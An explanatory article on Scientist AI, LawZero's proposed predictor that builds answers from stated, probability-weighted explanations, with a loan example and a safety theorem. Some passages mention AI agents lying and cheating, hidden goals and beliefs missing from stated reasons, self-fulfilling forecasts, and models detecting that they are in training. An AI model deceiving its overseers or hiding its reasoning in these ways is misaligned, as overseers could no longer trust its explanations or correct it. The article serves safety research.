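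A bank could have a language model turn its lending policy into code and enter figures from applicants' letters. Suppose an applicant earns 100 and has 25 in savings, which gives exactly the 225 points needed for a loan, but the language model misreads the letter and enters an income of 90. The program computes 215 and refuses the loan. The applicant can see the 90, correct it and get the loan, which would be much harder if a network had gone straight from the letter to the decision. If the code also took off 10 points for certain postcodes, the applicant could see and dispute that line too. Somebody would have to compare the code with the bank's policy to learn whether the penalty came from the policy or from something the language model had picked up in training.

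## Scientist AI, a design in which stated explanations carry the prediction

A bank can write its lending policy as a program because the policy is a list of rules. Nobody has such a list for predicting whether an applicant will repay, so the bank might use a neural network that gives a probability without a reason. Scientist AI is a proposed design that would answer such questions by stating possible facts in ordinary language, giving each a probability, and computing the answer from those probabilities.

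Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the work on Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. Earlier that year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting on the world. They wanted it to help scientists, block harmful actions by AI agents, and support research on safer and more capable AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed version.

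### Separating claims from facts

An ordinary language model starts by learning to imitate text. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that people wrote that text while pursuing goals, so a model that imitates it picks up patterns that reflect those goals. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote what they did, which requires training data that separates what somebody said from what is true.

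Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting of the data contextualization. It turns every item into one of two kinds of record:

- **A factual observation** is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has run, or a proven statement.
- **A communication act** records that a particular source said something, along with the date and place.

For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would include the statement that the Society claimed this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Greetings and opinions are also attributed to whoever expressed them. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it.

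Most text, including most scientific theories, would enter as communication acts, so the system could doubt the current consensus. The designers could still mark some scientific statements as facts, which would give them a good deal of influence over what the system believes. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

### From a letter to a probability

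A system trained on these records must still work out which claims are true. The design divides this work between two trained components. The Explainer proposes statements that could help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. If a record shows that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must propose "x is true". The proposed statements are latent variables because the data don't directly show whether they are true.

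Suppose an applicant's letter gives their income as 85, in thousands of dollars, and the bank asks whether they will repay a loan. All the probabilities in this example are invented. The Explainer proposes two statements:

- The applicant earns at least 85.
- The applicant will still have a job in a year.

The Predictor gives the income statement a probability of 80%, which should reflect how reliable such letters are. Suppose half of similar applicants earn at least 85, 80% of those say so in their letters, and 20% of the others falsely claim to. Out of 100 applicants, 40 make the claim truthfully and 10 falsely, so it is true for 80% of those who make it.

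It gives the job statement 90%, whatever the applicant earns, and estimates the chance of repayment for each combination:

| Earns at least 85 | Keeps a job | Chance of this combination | Chance of repayment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72% | 95% | 68.4% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 50% | 4.0% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 70% | 12.6% |
| No | No | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

The products add up to 85.4%, which is the system's answer. If a loan officer finds reason to doubt the letter and lowers the 80% to 30%, the answer falls to about 73%. A language model's chain of thought, by contrast, may have little effect on its answer.

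Two statements have only four combinations of true and false, but 30 have more than a billion. The system therefore picks true or false for each statement at random, according to the probability that it is true, and has the Predictor answer the question assuming those values. It repeats this many times, with different sets of statements if necessary, and averages the results.

The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare direct answers to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and answers built from stated steps to the slower System 2. A direct answer is a number from a neural network with no stated reasons, so a bank that must give its applicants reasons would have to avoid this mode.

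Even in the slower mode, a neural network produces every probability in the table. If it estimated a 95% chance of repayment partly from the applicant's postcode, the explanation would show this only if the Explainer had proposed a statement about postcodes. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when a concept's score carries information about more than that concept.

### Why a hollow reason should raise the training error

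In theory, the correct probabilities come from explicit causal models. Bengio and colleagues consider all the structural causal models that can be written as computer programs. Each starts with a probability that is higher for shorter programs, and gains probability if it explains the data well. The correct answer to a question, called the Bayesian posterior, is the average of all the models' answers, weighted by these probabilities.

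No computer could go through every such program, so developers would train the Predictor to approximate the average. The causal models define what the network should answer, but the network doesn't have to contain one that a person could read.

The training error would be zero only if every answer matched the posterior. Correct probabilities are consistent with one another, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should reveal an error. Suppose the Predictor directly gives the loan applicant a 40% chance of repaying because it has learned to lower its estimate for their postcode, but the stated reason is that the applicant might lose their job. The numbers in the table imply an 85.4% chance of repaying, and the chance would be 44% even if the applicant were certain to lose their job. At least one of the probabilities must be wrong, and training should push the network to correct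 it.

The network could also remove the contradiction by lowering its estimates of how often people with jobs repay. But it uses the same estimates for other applicants, and the data include whether many of them repaid, so lowering the estimates would cause errors in those predictions. Nobody rates how convincing the explanation sounds, so training wouldn't directly reward a persuasive one.

This argument requires that training bring the network close to the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues assume will happen with enough computing power. It also requires that the network use statements with the same meaning people do. The network might instead come to use "The applicant earns at least 85" to mean "the applicant writes like someone who earns at least 85". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because the same words have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions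 and measurements.

They also assume that facts compress the data better than imitation does. Suppose 1,000 documents in ten languages give a compound's melting point as 80°C. One fact, plus the rule that chemists usually report what they measure, can explain all of them. A model that only imitates has to account for each kind of source separately, so it is longer and starts with a lower probability. People's beliefs also usually have causes in the world, which is another reason to expect good causal models to include the facts behind what people say.

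The assumption is weaker when many people make the same mistake. If all 1,000 documents copied the figure from one handbook, "the handbook lists 80°C" is about as short an explanation as "the compound melts at 80°C". Measuring the melting point would settle the question, but no such measurement exists for much of history, politics and everyday life.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumptions about meaning and compression by experiment. One test would use pairs of nearly identical sentences, one asking about a claim and the other about the corresponding fact, and check whether paraphrasing or translating them changes the answers.

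### What the safety theorem bounds

For the safety argument to hold, developers must not train or select a Predictor based on what its answers cause in the world. This rules out choosing between versions by comparing their accuracy after release, because a forecaster can score well by making its own forecasts come true.

The Predictor still has to account for the effects of its answers. Suppose a published forecast of a fuel shortage makes people hoard, so that the chance of a shortage is 20% plus half the published figure. Publishing 20% would raise the chance to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would be correct once published. The design treats publication as an intervention, do(forecast = q), and separate code looks for a value of q that remains correct once published. A guardrail in that code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified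 harm too much.

The theorem states that at every step of training

chance of having a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the designers allow. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by training error. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors in a group.

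Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages for the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

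They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, one mistaken generalization, such as treating all friendly messages as safe, could cause thousands of errors at once. The proof takes only a few lines once we assume C is finite. The hard part is determining whether C × R is small, and they say neither number can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

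The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, dangers that the data don't reveal, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also doesn't show that the Predictor's explanations are faithful, because "dangerous" refers only to harm.

### Objections and replies

A network's weights might hold information that never appears in its statements. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that people could ask the Predictor whether something is true, instead of what a person would say about it. They add that the Explainer should state any relevant belief that language can express, but they accept that other beliefs may stay hidden.

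The safety argument for Scientist AI falls back on the theorem, since a hidden goal could do serious harm only through a rare pattern of coordinated errors. This argument doesn't help a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused, because a hidden belief about postcodes could cause a single refusal without any coordination.

The Predictor can only approximate the posterior because exact inference is infeasible, and its data are limited. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing would bring the network closer to the correct answers, because the training objective has only one best solution. The 2026 paper adds that the system can leave a safety margin around its estimates and withhold an answer when it is too uncertain.

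Bengio and colleagues also prove that seriously overconfident answers become rare with enough training. In one version of their definition, an answer is overconfident if the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior, and most of a sceptic's doubts would be about that assumption. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much computing the training would take.

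**A system that doesn't act may not learn causes.** Observations alone generally don't determine what causes what, so critics doubt that a system that can't experiment freely could do much science. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without an agent. In the 2026 design, people or separate, auditable code could carry out the experiments. The results could serve as context for the current question or as training data for a later version.

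When the data don't determine the causes, the system should report its uncertainty. For the machine with two matching digits, a Predictor that considered the copying and hidden-coin models equally likely should give a 75% chance that Y will be 1 if we set X to 1. It should mention both models in its explanation.

A Scientist AI can learn from experiments that others perform, which seems a good reply to the claim that it can't learn causes at all. It may still learn more slowly than an agent that chooses its own experiments and trains on the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the worry that agents would outcompete it, but leave the design of a full research agent for later work.

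### What LawZero has built so far

As of early December 2026, LawZero has published no measurements from a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper contains definitions, arguments and proofs but no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments that would test its assumptions.

LawZero's research page features one experimental paper, which studies existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal states at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The experiment may help show whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test an Explainer or a Predictor.

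Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 program by Tristan Deleu and others as an early implementation of this kind of training objective. The program estimates probabilities for graphs of arrows between variables, a much smaller task than judging any statement in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence about the approach, though they don't plan to build the Predictor itself from such a model.

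LawZero now has more resources for such tests. It announced on 27 July 2026 that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating core components at scale, and on 16 September 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A guardrail could block the right actions for reasons it doesn't state, so researchers would have to test its explanations separately from its decisions.
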